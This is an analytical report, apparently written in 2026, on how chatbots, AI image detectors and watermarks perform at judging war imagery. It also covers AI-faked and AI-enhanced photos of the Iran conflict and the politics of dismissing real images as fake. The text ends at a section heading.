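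Full Fact began a longer test in February 2026. Its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question about a claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, and again afterward. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 before publication and six after. Some entries cover several models, and Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so the results do not give an error rate.

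In most of the errors, a chatbot called a fake real or put real footage in the wrong place. But Gemini 3.1 Pro called a real video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact published its correction. The test is poorly suited to measuring how often chatbots dismiss real footage, because fact-checkers mostly investigate false claims, so the chatbots had few chances to reject a real, correctly captioned picture.

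OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app and had supplied links to posts instead of the images. The second point matters because a chatbot that can't open a link can judge only the words it is given. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a later retest. But Full Fact had probably published its corrections by then, so the retest is weak evidence of how Gemini handles a new picture.

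Two larger tests did not involve judging images. In one, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), journalists in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and in 76 percent of Gemini's. Gemini's figure was high largely because of poor sourcing. Across all four assistants, 20 percent of the answers had major problems with accuracy.

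NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported better results, with chatbots debunking false narratives about three-quarters of the time on average. These were written claims, which a chatbot can compare directly with published articles.

A newer image test, *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), found almost the opposite of the Tow Center's result. It showed 200 real photographs and 1,200 AI-generated ones to GPT-5.1, two Gemini 3 models and the Chinese model Qwen3-VL. In 800 judgements of real photographs, the models never labelled one as AI-generated. But they caught only 44 percent of the fakes on average, and only 6 percent of those from the best Google image generator in the test.

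The pictures showed things like dented cars and spoiled food, not bombed streets, and the models judged them without searching the web. The lack of searching may explain part of the difference, because false accusations in the Tow Center's test often resulted from a failed web search. The models were also newer.

The result also means that a chatbot's verdict that a picture is real is weak evidence, because these models called most of the fakes real too. Their stated confidence was not a reliable guide to which verdicts were correct. GPT-5.1 was right 65 percent of the time when it rated its confidence at 5 out of 7, but only 29 percent of the time at 7 out of 7.

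### What a detector's score means

An AI detector is usually a neural network trained on many pictures labelled as real or AI-generated. It detects statistical differences between the two groups, often in texture and noise too fine for people to see. It gives each new picture a score, such as 80 percent likely to be AI-generated, and labels the picture AI-generated if the score is above a threshold. A false positive is a real picture that scores above the threshold.

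A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more fakes. In an extreme case, Tan and colleagues found that a research detector called UnivFD labelled none of the 1,200 fakes as AI-generated. A detector like that will rarely mislabel a real photograph, but only because it rarely labels any image as AI-generated.

Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five commercial detectors on 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war. They counted any score of 50 percent or more as classifying the photograph as AI-generated. Ten of the 75 results, or 13 percent, were wrong. ScamAI made six of the errors, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine made no errors.

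Fifteen pictures are too few to rank the tools reliably. A detector that wrongly flags one real picture in ten would still flag none of the 15 about a fifth of the time. The test does show how easily someone can get a false positive by trying several tools. ScamAI alone flagged six pictures, so anyone who ran all five detectors would have seen at least six of the 15 real pictures flagged as AI-generated.

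### Why a good detector makes many false accusations

When most images are real, even a fairly accurate detector can wrongly flag many of them as AI-generated. Suppose people upload 1,000 images, of which 900 are real and 100 are AI-generated. A detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real images will flag 90 fakes and 45 real images. A third of the 135 flagged images are real, even though the detector classifies 95 percent of real images correctly.

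The share of false accusations depends on how common fakes are, as the table shows for the same detector.

| Fakes among 1,000 images | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% |

At the 13 percent false-positive rate that Blachez and colleagues found, the detector in the middle row would flag 120 real images instead of 45, and more than half of the images it flagged would be real. Nobody knows what share of the images people uploaded during the war were fake. Users probably upload pictures they already doubt, which may include a higher share of fakes than their feeds as a whole.

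The same problem affects a single score. Hive's detector gave Netanyahu's authentic café video a 96.9 percent probability of being AI-generated, and users shared the result as proof that he was dead. If such a score is accurate for a collection in which half the videos are fake, the videos that get it include about 31 fakes for every real one. If only one video in ten is fake, real videos are nine times as common as fakes, so the ratio drops to about 3.5 to 1, and a video with that score has a 78 percent chance of being fake. If one in 100 is fake, the chance is 24 percent.

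The café's own recordings also made a fake far less likely, but the detector's score did not take them into account.

### What compression and re-uploading do

Social media platforms often shrink and compress pictures, which removes some of the fine detail that detectors rely on. Rawad Baroud, chief executive of ZeroGPT, told Blachez and colleagues that this can lead to false accusations. He said blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can have the same effect, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities.

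The largest test of re-sharing found that it mostly makes detectors mistake AI-generated images for real ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, collected 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images, including pictures of war. They sent each image through platforms such as WhatsApp, Telegram and X two to six times, then tested 17 research detectors. Fourteen caught fewer fakes after re-sharing. The share of fakes caught by one detector, SAFE, fell from 98 percent to less than 1 percent.

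Twelve of the 17 detectors became more accurate on real images, probably because compression had removed traces that they would have mistaken for signs of AI. But for the exceptions, even a small drop in accuracy could mean many more false accusations. One of them, DNF, fell from about 99 percent accuracy on the original real images to about 94 percent on the re-shared ones, so its false-positive rate rose from about 1 percent to more than 5 percent.

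Some programs had more trouble with pictures that had been photographed from a screen or scanned from a printout. The share of real pictures wrongly labeled AI-generated rose from 8 to 26 percent for a detector called Fusing, and from 7 to 23 percent for GPT-4o, an older model behind ChatGPT. Other detectors became less likely to mislabel real pictures, so no single correction to a score would work for all of them. Li and colleagues had trained most of the detectors on part of their own collection, so the detectors were probably more accurate in these tests than they would be on unfamiliar pictures.

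### What AI enhancement does

AI enhancement causes a different problem, because a detector may correctly detect AI editing in a picture of a real event. Blachez and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to improve the lighting in their 15 war photographs and blur unimportant parts of the background. ScamAI then flagged 93 percent of the edited pictures as AI-generated, while AI or Not flagged 87 percent and ZeroGPT flagged 80 percent. Hive and Sightengine each flagged 27 percent.

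ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, said his company's model is meant to flag any use of an AI filter. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said his basic model looks for pictures that are fully generated or heavily edited. A user who sees the label "AI-generated" may not know which of these it means. Blachez and colleagues think Hive's result was caused by a filter or light edit that blurred the background of Netanyahu's café video.

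Less sensitive detectors can miss fakes. Blachez and colleagues used AI to make 15 fakes by changing what the photographs meant, for example by adding a missile strike. Sightengine, which had cleared every authentic photograph, caught only five of the fakes, while AI or Not caught all 15. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 original and edited images.

### What a SynthID watermark can prove

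SynthID avoids some of these problems by checking for a deliberate mark instead of guessing from a picture's appearance. When a Google tool generates an image, SynthID makes tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see but a matching detector can recognise. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), the mark is designed to survive cropping, compression and screenshots.

If the detector finds the mark, that is strong evidence that a tool using SynthID made or edited the picture. This is how Spanish fact-checkers identified the fake schoolbag that an Iranian embassy posted. But Google's tools also add the mark when someone edits a real photograph, and it doesn't show how much they changed, so a marked picture may still show a real event.

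If the detector finds no mark, the picture could be a photograph or a fake from a generator that does not use SynthID. Many generators that people can run on their own computers add no watermark. Tan and colleagues also point out that having another AI model slightly repaint a picture can remove its watermark. OpenAI's checking tool makes no definitive claim when it finds no signal, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*, an article on a personal website.

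Gemini's use of SynthID can blur this distinction. When a user asks whether a picture is AI-generated, Gemini checks for the SynthID watermark and also uses "its own reasoning", according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. The watermark check is reliable when it finds a mark, but the reasoning has the weaknesses of any other chatbot answer. In November 2025, AFP (2025) reported that Gemini had called a picture of a protest genuine even though Gemini had generated it.

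### What has improved since March 2026

Watermark checks are now easier to use and cover more generators. In May, Google extended them to Search and Chrome, according to Tarre's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026). OpenAI also began adding SynthID watermarks to its images. The Gemini app can now also read content credentials, which are signed records of where a file came from, according to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*.

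On 7 October, Google opened a public website that checks for marks from its own tools and those of its partners (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Support for Apple's models is due "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). Wider coverage will expose more fakes, but a camera photograph still has no SynthID mark.

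These image tests can't show how much chatbots have improved at judging war footage, because companies have since released newer models. Chatbots do seem to benefit from published fact-checks. In Full Fact's test, every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window for a real one corrected itself after the fact-check appeared. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok mentioned Factnameh 560 times in the first 40 days of the war, often in replies about Minab. ASL19 counted only those replies, so the figure doesn't show how often Grok was right overall.

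Some fact-checkers may be keeping their work out of chatbots' answers without knowing it. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6 percent of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6 percent did not know whether they did.

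## When was doubt about an image justified?

People who distrusted pictures of the war were sometimes right. In March 2026, European photo agencies and news outlets discovered that they had distributed AI-generated pictures from an Iranian supplier. The same month, a state-linked Iranian newspaper's satellite image of a bombed American base turned out to be fake. Other pictures showed real events but contained false details added by software.

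### The SalamPix pictures

SalamPix, an Iranian photo agency, supplied pictures to Abaca Press in France. Abaca passed them to larger agencies, including dpa Picture Alliance in Germany and ANP in the Netherlands, whose customers are newspapers and broadcasters.

The Belgian agency Belga raised the alarm, according to Paul Melcher, a photo-industry analyst writing in Kaptur. ANP then examined the files, found several signs that they were not authentic, and blocked about 1,000 SalamPix pictures. It warned the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws, which had used three of them. RTL removed them and published an explanation.

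The German magazine Der Spiegel had the forensics company Neuramancer test five suspicious pictures. According to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*, Neuramancer classified three as likely AI-generated: an Iranian aircraft carrier seen from above, Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and an embassy building in Niger. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, had traces of the image generator Flux 2. Neuramancer found nothing wrong with the fifth, which showed Iranian schoolgirls. Der Spiegel removed several images from its coverage.

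DW found that it had used SalamPix pictures too. It removed them all and added a correction to each article. One of the fakes it identified supposedly showed a member of the security forces firing at protesters in Tehran on 8 January. The man's shoes did not match, and part of his hand was missing.

An Iranian photographer admitted passing on pictures from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guard without labelling them. The admission explains how some of the pictures reached the agencies, but not who made each fake or why. The picture of the gunman would have embarrassed the Guard, which took part in the real crackdown on protesters, so it is hard to explain all the fakes as pro-government propaganda.

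### Why the agencies passed them on

ANP receives about 60,000 pictures a day from 129 partner agencies, according to Kaptur. Checking each one for ten seconds would take about 167 hours of staff time. Agencies therefore vet a supplier once and mostly trust what it sends afterwards. Under a principle known as "agency privilege", German courts similarly let publishers rely on recognised agencies unless they have a concrete reason for doubt.

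Several respected agencies and publications may carry the same picture but all depend on one check made when it was first distributed. Abaca, dpa Picture Alliance and Der Spiegel all carried the aircraft carrier picture, but this did not amount to three independent confirmations. Abaca also distributed Kouchari's photographs from Niloofar Square, which had better support because a second photographer had recorded the same scene.

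Such mistakes are fairly common. Lars Bauernschmitt of the Hochschule Hannover surveyed 534 people in the industry and found that 23.6 percent of media outlets had published AI-generated material by accident, up from 18.6 percent a year earlier. The figure counts only outlets that knew of their mistake, and it doesn't measure what share of their pictures was fake, which was probably tiny.

### Real photographs with invented details

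One widely shared photograph shows an American pilot who has just parachuted from his jet kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man. The pilot seems to have only four fingers on each hand. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) reports that AFP's fact-checkers also found Google's SynthID watermark in the picture, which several news outlets had published.

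But the confrontation appears to have happened. A video of the same scene began circulating on 2 March, and satellite images confirmed the location. Reports that day said Kuwait had shot down three American warplanes by mistake. The fact-checkers then found an earlier copy of the photograph on Telegram that was blurry but otherwise identical to the sharp one. Detection tools classified it as real. Someone had probably used Google's AI to sharpen the photograph.

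Such software invents missing detail, so the sharp picture can't show what the pilot's face looked like, although the figures and their positions match the blurry photograph. Neither "real" nor "AI-generated" fully fits the picture, because a camera captured the scene and software added the fine detail. Calling it "AI-generated" would lead people to think the confrontation never happened, and calling it "real" would lead them to trust the face.

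A picture of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq also carries a SynthID mark. The original photograph shows the same place with a far smaller fire and less smoke. The alteration matters more here because people shared the picture to show the size of the fire, which the software had changed.

AI enhancement can invent details about the main fact in dispute. After federal agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January, someone used AI to enhance a grainy frame from a genuine video. Some viewers thought the enhanced image showed a weapon in Pretti's hand, but he was holding a phone.

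Evangelos Kanoulas, a professor of AI at the University of Amsterdam, told AFP that such pictures lead people to doubt authentic images as well. This is plausible, but it is an expert opinion, and he cited no measurement.

### A fake picture of a real attack

The Tehran Times, a state-linked English-language newspaper, posted two satellite images on X that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. The post had more than 950,000 views. DW found that the "before" picture was a Google Earth image from 10 February 2025, with every vehicle in the same position. It showed a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain. The "after" picture was AI-generated, and some buildings had changed shape.

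Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain. The New York Times published authentic images from Planet Labs and Airbus that showed damage there. A viewer who recognized the fake and concluded that the base was unharmed would have been wrong.

Jeremy Binnie of the defence intelligence company Janes told The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that one AI mock-up, which showed an American naval base in Bahrain after an attack, had closely matched the real damage. He may have meant the Tehran Times picture, since DW traced that to Bahrain, though The National describes the two separately. Either way, the mock-up was not evidence of the damage, because people could tell that it was accurate only by comparing it with authentic information.

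Few people know what a real satellite image should look like. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW that most viewers would probably miss a small change. Forgers also impersonated experts. One X account posed as MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite images, and shared a fake picture of burning oil fields in Qatar.

### The loss of satellite images

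A satellite company can sometimes use its own pictures to check whether an image is real. When images circulated that showed the airport terminal in Niamey, Niger, on fire, the American company Vantor confirmed from its satellite imagery that they were fake, according to the Taipei Times (2026). During the Iran war, checks like this became slower and then mostly unavailable. Planet Labs, whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day, changed its rules several times.

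| Date in 2026 | Access to Planet's images of the region |
|---|---|
| Before 6 March | Usually within hours |
| 6 March | Four-day delay for the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| About 11 March | Two-week delay, now also covering all of Iran |
| 4 April | Indefinite hold on images from about 9 March onwards, with case-by-case exceptions |
| Early July | Access restored to about 250,000 images |
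| November | New restrictions, also affecting Gaza and southern Lebanon |

CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) gives the dates for March and April. Кенер's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026) reports the July release, and Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reports the later restrictions.

In March, Planet and Vantor said they were not acting on government orders, according to The Decoder. In April, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to withhold images voluntarily. Planet had said it delayed images earlier because Iran might use them to choose targets. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from American companies. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told the magazine that a two-week delay solved the targeting problem, but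 he wasn't sure an indefinite hold did.

Even four days is a long time when a fake can get millions of views within hours. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick said independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike. Without them, he said, people must "trust state claims at the moment we should be testing them." The Minab school was hit before the restrictions began, and Strick said early Planet images were central to documenting the damage there.

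As partial substitutes, journalists bought pictures from the European company Airbus and used the European Union's Copernicus satellites, whose images are less detailed. A coarse image may show that a large building is gone but not what kind of building it was. The restrictions make it harder to identify destroyed buildings and the weapons used on them, according to a New York Times opinion video summarised by Abdel-Ghani (2026) in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*.

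### Calibrated doubt and blanket dismissal

Iranian state-affiliated media also published satellite images of damage to American bases. These outlets had an obvious motive to exaggerate, and the Tehran Times had already posted a fake. Washington Post reporters matched 128 of the images to real locations and compared 109 of those with pictures from Copernicus's Sentinel-2 satellites, according to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026). They also used older Planet images.

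The comparisons suggested that the Iranian images were authentic. The Post documented damage to 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. It also found ten damaged structures that the Iranian images did not show.

The reporters showed calibrated doubt. They withheld judgement until they could check, and they let the result change their view. Blanket dismissal means rejecting a picture because of who published it or what kind of picture it is, whatever a check might find. A careful doubter and a dismissive one may both refuse to believe a picture on the first day, but they respond differently when evidence arrives or when someone asks what evidence would change their mind.

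ANP blocked about 1,000 pictures but had not found that all of them were AI-generated, so the block is not proof that they were. An agency vouches for what it distributes, and it can withdraw a picture it can no longer vouch for without claiming that the picture is fake.

Waiting for a check can also be dangerous. Alimardani and Rigot write that during the June 2025 war, Iranians treated Israeli warnings of strikes as suspect by default, which put them at greater risk. They had some reason for suspicion, because the warnings were often vague and AI-generated alerts were also circulating. But someone who can't tell whether a warning is genuine may be wise to leave while still unsure.

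### When one fake makes the next picture less credible

Finding one fake is a good reason to trust its source less, but how much less depends on how people found it. Suppose 950 of 1,000 photo agencies are careful, and one in 1,000 of their pictures is fake. The other 50 are careless, and one in ten of their pictures is fake. If someone checks one random picture from each agency, they should find about one fake from the careful agencies and five from the careless ones.

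An agency caught this way is therefore probably careless. Its next picture has about an 8 percent chance of being fake, compared with 0.6 percent for an agency about which nothing is known, but it is still probably real.

The conclusion is weaker if critics search an agency's entire archive for mistakes, because they should expect to find about one fake in 1,000 pictures even at a careful agency. Similarly, Der Spiegel chose five SalamPix pictures that already looked suspicious, so Neuramancer's findings don't mean that four-fifths of the agency's pictures were fake. The case against SalamPix is stronger because the fakes covered several unrelated subjects and a photographer had admitted passing on unlabelled material.

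A fake is also a better reason to doubt another picture when the same people were responsible for both. In 2006, Reuters withdrew all 920 photographs by Adnan Hajj after he digitally thickened the smoke over Beirut in one of them. That was reasonable because he had taken and edited the others too. In September 2026, Iran published another official portrait of Mojtaba Khamenei that was made with AI, according to *La nueva foto oficial del líder supremo de Irán también está creada* (Díaz-Merry, 2026). Viewers have good reason to distrust the next official portrait, but much less reason to distrust an independent photographer working in Tehran.

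A source's record matters most when there is no other evidence about an image. Once journalists had matched the foreign minister's photograph of the graves in Minab to the cemetery, the embassy's fake schoolbag image was no longer a good reason to doubt where the photograph was taken.

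## Who gained from calling real images fake?

Several governments and movements had a motive to dismiss real pictures, but there is little evidence that doing so helped any of them. Strictly defined, a liar's dividend requires real evidence, a speaker with reason to know it is real, and a denial that persuades an audience or eases pressure on someone. Donald Trump's claim that Iran's explosive boats were AI-generated meets the first two conditions. Iranian officials had reason to know that evidence of their crackdown in January 2026 was real, but they more often disputed the number of deaths and who was to blame than the pictures themselves. Most opposition supporters who rejected pictures of civilian deaths probably believed the pictures were fake.

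### The "kamikaze boats"

On 15 March, Trump accused Iran of using AI to invent military successes and public support, first on his platform Truth Social and then to reporters on Air Force One. He wrote that Iran had shown "phony" kamikaze boats attacking ships and that "these Boats don't exist".

Late on 11 March, two tankers, the Safesea Vishnu and the Zefyros, caught fire at an anchorage in southern Iraq. Baertlein (2026) reported for Reuters that, in an early assessment, the American owner of the Safesea Vishnu said two unmanned boats packed with explosives had rammed the ship. India's shipping directorate confirmed the death of an Indian sailor and cited preliminary reports of a "white-coloured unmanned speedboat carrying explosives", according to the shipping news site Riviera. Cai (2026) reported in *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* that Reuters had also verified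 footage from the port of Basra showing Iranian boats appearing to attack both tankers.

Iran's state broadcaster said an underwater drone carried out the attack, Lloyd's List reported. That fits poorly with Trump's theory that Iran had made up surface boats to look tough.

Trump gave his reasons to reporters on the plane, according to a transcript published by Senate Democrats (*President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One*, 2026). He said that American forces would have hit the boats if they existed, and that nobody had seen them. Neither point concerns the footage, and the second was wrong. Britain's maritime agency had publicly reported that an unmanned vessel hit another tanker off Oman on 1 March and killed a crew member, according to gCaptain. Even Fox News had covered the boats two days before Trump spoke (Bussey, *Iran deploys explosive ‘suicide skiffs’ disguised as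 fishing boats*, 2026).

Trump therefore had good reason to know the boats were real. He could also have asked his military, as he said he did about the pictures of the USS Abraham Lincoln on fire. But this does not prove that he knew, because he did not say which footage he meant, and he may have seen a fake clip and assumed the rest was fake too.

The denial suited his policy. Days earlier, he had told oil companies to use the Strait of Hormuz because "just about all of [Iran's] navy is gone", according to TimesLIVE's *Merchant ships on front lines in Strait of Hormuz, fuel tankers attacked* (2026). On the plane, he said he was asking roughly seven countries to help police the strait, which he called a very small endeavour. Boats that could set tankers on fire made both requests look riskier. But there is no evidence that any shipping company or government believed the denial, and those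 with ships in the area had the maritime agency's warning. The claim may have persuaded some American voters, but nobody appears to have measured what they believed about the boats.

### The aircraft carrier and the rally

Trump was right that pictures of the USS Abraham Lincoln on fire were fake, so his claim was not an example of the liar's dividend. The Revolutionary Guard had cited the fake footage as evidence of a successful attack, according to The Signal's *Seeing things*.

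However, Trump used the carrier as an example of a much broader claim, that "Buildings and Ships that are shown to be on fire are not", which would also cover the tankers off Iraq. He accused American media of working with Iran on the story and suggested charging them with treason, although Cai reported that few Western outlets had picked up Iran's claim.

His third example was a rally for Mojtaba Khamenei, the new supreme leader. He told reporters that pictures of about 250,000 people in a square were "totally AI generated" and that the rally "never took place". Reuters and many other news organisations had published photographs of crowds in Tehran after the announcement. A brief Reuters search found no Western report that gave the 250,000 figure, so the outlets he blamed may never have used it.

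Someone could reasonably doubt that 250,000 people fitted into the square without doubting the photographs of the crowd. At a dense four people per square metre, that many people would fill 62,500 square metres, or almost nine football pitches.

Trump's main argument was that Iranians hate their leaders too much to attend such a rally. But an unpopular government can still assemble a large crowd. In January, a fact-checker told DW that the authorities arranged pro-government gatherings and provided placards and transport.

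It is less clear that Trump had reason to know the rally was real. The New York Times had publicly defended its photograph of Enghelab Square on 11 March, as TheWrap reported. But Trump said the pictures had surprised him and that he had "found out today" they were AI-generated. He may have seen the false analysis of that photograph and believed it. People also had some reason to suspect such pictures, because DW had found an AI-generated video of a pro-government crowd in January.

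He had made the same mistake in August 2024, when he falsely claimed that Kamala Harris, his opponent in the presidential election, had "A.I.'d" a photograph of a crowd at an airport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump, railing about crowd sizes* (2024). That error gave him a reason to check the next time, but it also suggests that he readily believes such claims when they suit him.

When a reporter on the same flight asked about the Minab school, Trump said only that the strike was under investigation. In July he suggested that images of it might be AI-generated, though the US military's findings gave him strong reason to know what had happened. But there is no sign that his remark delayed the Pentagon's inquiry, which was still unfinished when he made it.

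### The pressure on journalists

On 14 March, the day before Trump's AI claims, Brendan Carr threatened the licences of broadcasters that did not "correct course" in their war coverage. Carr chairs the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasters. He accused news outlets of "hoaxes and news distortions", according to The Signal. Trump praised Carr in the same post in which he denied that the boats existed.

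Carr made his threat before Trump made his claims about AI, so the claims can't have caused it. They did give Trump's supporters another argument for it, since a broadcaster that knowingly showed invented events would deserve punishment more than one that was merely critical. Parts of Trump's complaint had nothing to do with images or broadcasting. He attacked the Wall Street Journal over a report that Iran had hit five American refuelling planes, while confirming that one of them was damaged.

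The clearest effect of the accusation, seen in the transcript of the flight, was that a journalist briefly had to answer for his coverage instead of asking about the war. Trump asked him whether he had known that the rally was fake, and when the journalist said no, Trump insisted that he had. The advantage was small, because the questions soon returned to Trump's plans for Iran.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told a briefing on 19 March that AI images made it look as if something was happening "when the exact opposite is", Tuquero (2026) reported for PolitiFact. He was also talking about the Abraham Lincoln, so he was right about that footage. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab told Tuquero that the White House seemed increasingly set on "linking any setback in the war effort to Iranian disinformation". The dismissal of the boat footage fits Brooking's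 description, since the attack on the tankers was a real setback.

### The evidence of the January crackdown

Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters in January 2026. The crackdown peaked on 8 and 9 January, and the authorities cut almost all internet and telephone access on the 8th. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) reports that people in Shiraz photographed blood on the pavement with their phones pointed at the ground, because security forces might have seen a raised phone. Guards searched phones at checkpoints and arrested people who had pictures of the protests.

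Much of the evidence that got out of Iran came from the Kahrizak forensic centre near Tehran, where families searched for relatives among the bodies. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Inside Kahrizak* describes 12 videos that an Iranian activist published after someone carried them out of the country. Spotlight's journalists matched the building in the videos to an architect's drawing.

BBC Verify obtained 392 leaked photographs of bodies, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Shayan Sardarizadeh on Identifying the Victims of Iran’s Deadly Protest Crackdown* (2026). The team identified 326 individuals, probably meaning that it could tell them apart, since only about 28 photographs had a readable name. More than 100 had the handwritten date 9 January. The journalists matched some of the names to reports of protesters' deaths and compared the labels and the room with those in the videos.

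Iran's state broadcaster accidentally supplied further evidence on 18 January, when it aired "An Autopsy of a Lie", a report that disputed high estimates of the death toll. The broadcaster explained that Kahrizak numbers bodies consecutively within each year. It also showed number 11,607 from 7 January and number 12,166 from 9 January, a difference of 559. Factnameh (2026) found number 12,554 in another video from 9 January, which raised the count to 947 bodies.

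Not all of those people died in the crackdown. Kahrizak normally receives 40 to 50 bodies a day, according to the state broadcaster, so two ordinary days would account for up to 100 of them. That still leaves about 850 more than usual at a single centre.

By April, the human rights group HRANA had confirmed more than 6,700 deaths and was investigating another 11,744 cases, according to Alimardani.

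### How the crackdown was denied

Iranian officials mostly used older forms of denial that did not depend on calling the images AI-generated. When the first videos from Kahrizak appeared, state television showed the centre, acknowledged that most of the dead were "normal people" and blamed "rioters" for the killings. According to Iran International, the official Kazem Gharibabadi put the death toll at 3,117, blamed the United States and Israel for the unrest, and accused people abroad of spreading "fabricated casualty figures".

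On 2 January, before the worst of the killing, Ahmad Alamolhoda, the supreme leader's representative in Razavi Khorasan province, claimed that Israeli and other hostile media filmed crowds and used AI to add anti-government chants. Iran International's *Khamenei’s representative says protest videos and chants are AI-made* (2026) notes that many independent videos had recorded such chants. His suspicion had some basis, because users had just accused an official Israeli account of posting an AI-altered protest picture, according to Al Bawaba's *Israel uses AI propaganda to fuel protests in Iran* (2026). But one altered picture would not explain videos of chanting from across the country.

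Government supporters called videos of the crackdown fake, old or AI-generated, according to Global Voices' *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026). After an AI-generated image of hundreds of bodies piled up in a Tehran morgue spread widely, pro-government accounts cited it to cast doubt on an authentic photograph of a young woman mourning at Kahrizak. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre* (2026) worked out where she was standing by matching a wall in the photograph to two verified videos and a satellite image.

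Officials who ran the morgue or commanded the security forces were better placed to know the truth than anyone else in these disputes. But the accounts that attacked the mourner's photograph may have belonged to ordinary supporters, and France 24 does not link them to the state.

The judiciary comes closer to meeting the strict test. In 2026 the opposition broadcaster Iran International shared an AI-generated video that supposedly showed guards moving political prisoners to a Revolutionary Guard base as human shields. The judiciary correctly called the video fake. According to Alimardani, it then used the video to dismiss evidence about the treatment of prisoners in general as enemy propaganda. The judiciary is part of the system that holds those prisoners, so it had every reason to know that some of the evidence was true. Alimardani says the government had already "taken advantage" of the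 video by the time Iran International removed it, but gives no evidence that the judiciary's statement changed anyone's mind.

### Yakoby's image of the bloody street

On 9 April, the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted a picture of people cleaning a blood-soaked street and presented it as the aftermath of the January massacres. He had also attacked the New York Times over its Enghelab Square photograph.

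BBC Verify's Shayan Sardarizadeh identified the picture as AI-generated within hours from its nonsensical Persian shop signs and the anatomical errors in the bodies. Yakoby deleted the picture, but users shared it thousands of times. In Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online*, an expert also pointed to a broom that blends into a hose. But a woman in Tehran had watched cleaning crews wash blood from the streets of her neighbourhood. She took no pictures because there were too many security forces nearby.

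Alimardani and Rigot argue that the picture gave the Iranian government the discredited fake it needed to support the claim that all evidence of the massacres was suspect. This inference is plausible, but they don't quote an official who used the picture that way. The picture also appeared three months after the killings, so it can't have helped the original denials. The judiciary's response to the prison video is better evidence that Iranian officials exploit their opponents' fakes.

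Later in April, Trump shared a collage of eight women and a screenshot of Yakoby's claim that Iran was about to hang them. The women were real, and all had been arrested by security forces or had disappeared after the protests, but someone had smoothed their faces with AI. Iran's judiciary called the post fake news and said the women faced prison at most. It had grounds to dispute the claim of eight executions, but one of the women, Bita Hemmati, had been under a death sentence since mid-April.

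Iran's embassy in South Africa then posted AI-generated pictures of eight women and joked that they too would be executed. The embassy labelled the pictures as AI-generated, and its caption ended with "Thanks to chatgpt". The joke implied that the prisoners in Trump's collage were no more real than the women the embassy had invented.

### Why opposition supporters rejected real deaths

Some opponents of the Iranian government wanted the war. An essay in New Lines Magazine describes diaspora Iranians who thanked Trump and Netanyahu for the bombing, and the writer was surprised to find similar views among people inside Iran. These supporters of the war hoped it would bring down a government that had just killed thousands of protesters. Photographs of children's graves in Minab or of the injured in Niloofar Square made that hope harder to defend.

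They also resented that state media documented the victims of foreign strikes but not the protesters killed in January. HonestReporting's *Iran's Invisible Dead* complained that international photo agencies were distributing almost nothing but pro-government pictures from Iran during the crackdown. People who had seen the state hide the deaths of protesters it killed could see even its authentic pictures of strike victims as propaganda.

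People with this motive may still have sincerely believed the images were fake. Most people abroad could not check what had happened in Minab, and the internet shutdown made it difficult to ask relatives. Those who kept calling the graves fake after journalists had located the cemetery had less excuse, but no one appears to have counted them.

The officials responsible for the strike would have gained most if the public doubted that children had died in Minab, whether or not they said anything about AI. The people who made these accusations had less to gain. In Chesney and Citron's account, the liar is also the one who benefits, but here a sincere mistake by one group could have protected another. There is no sign that it did, because American investigators reached their preliminary finding against the United States within two weeks.

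### Did Iran set out to destroy shared evidence?

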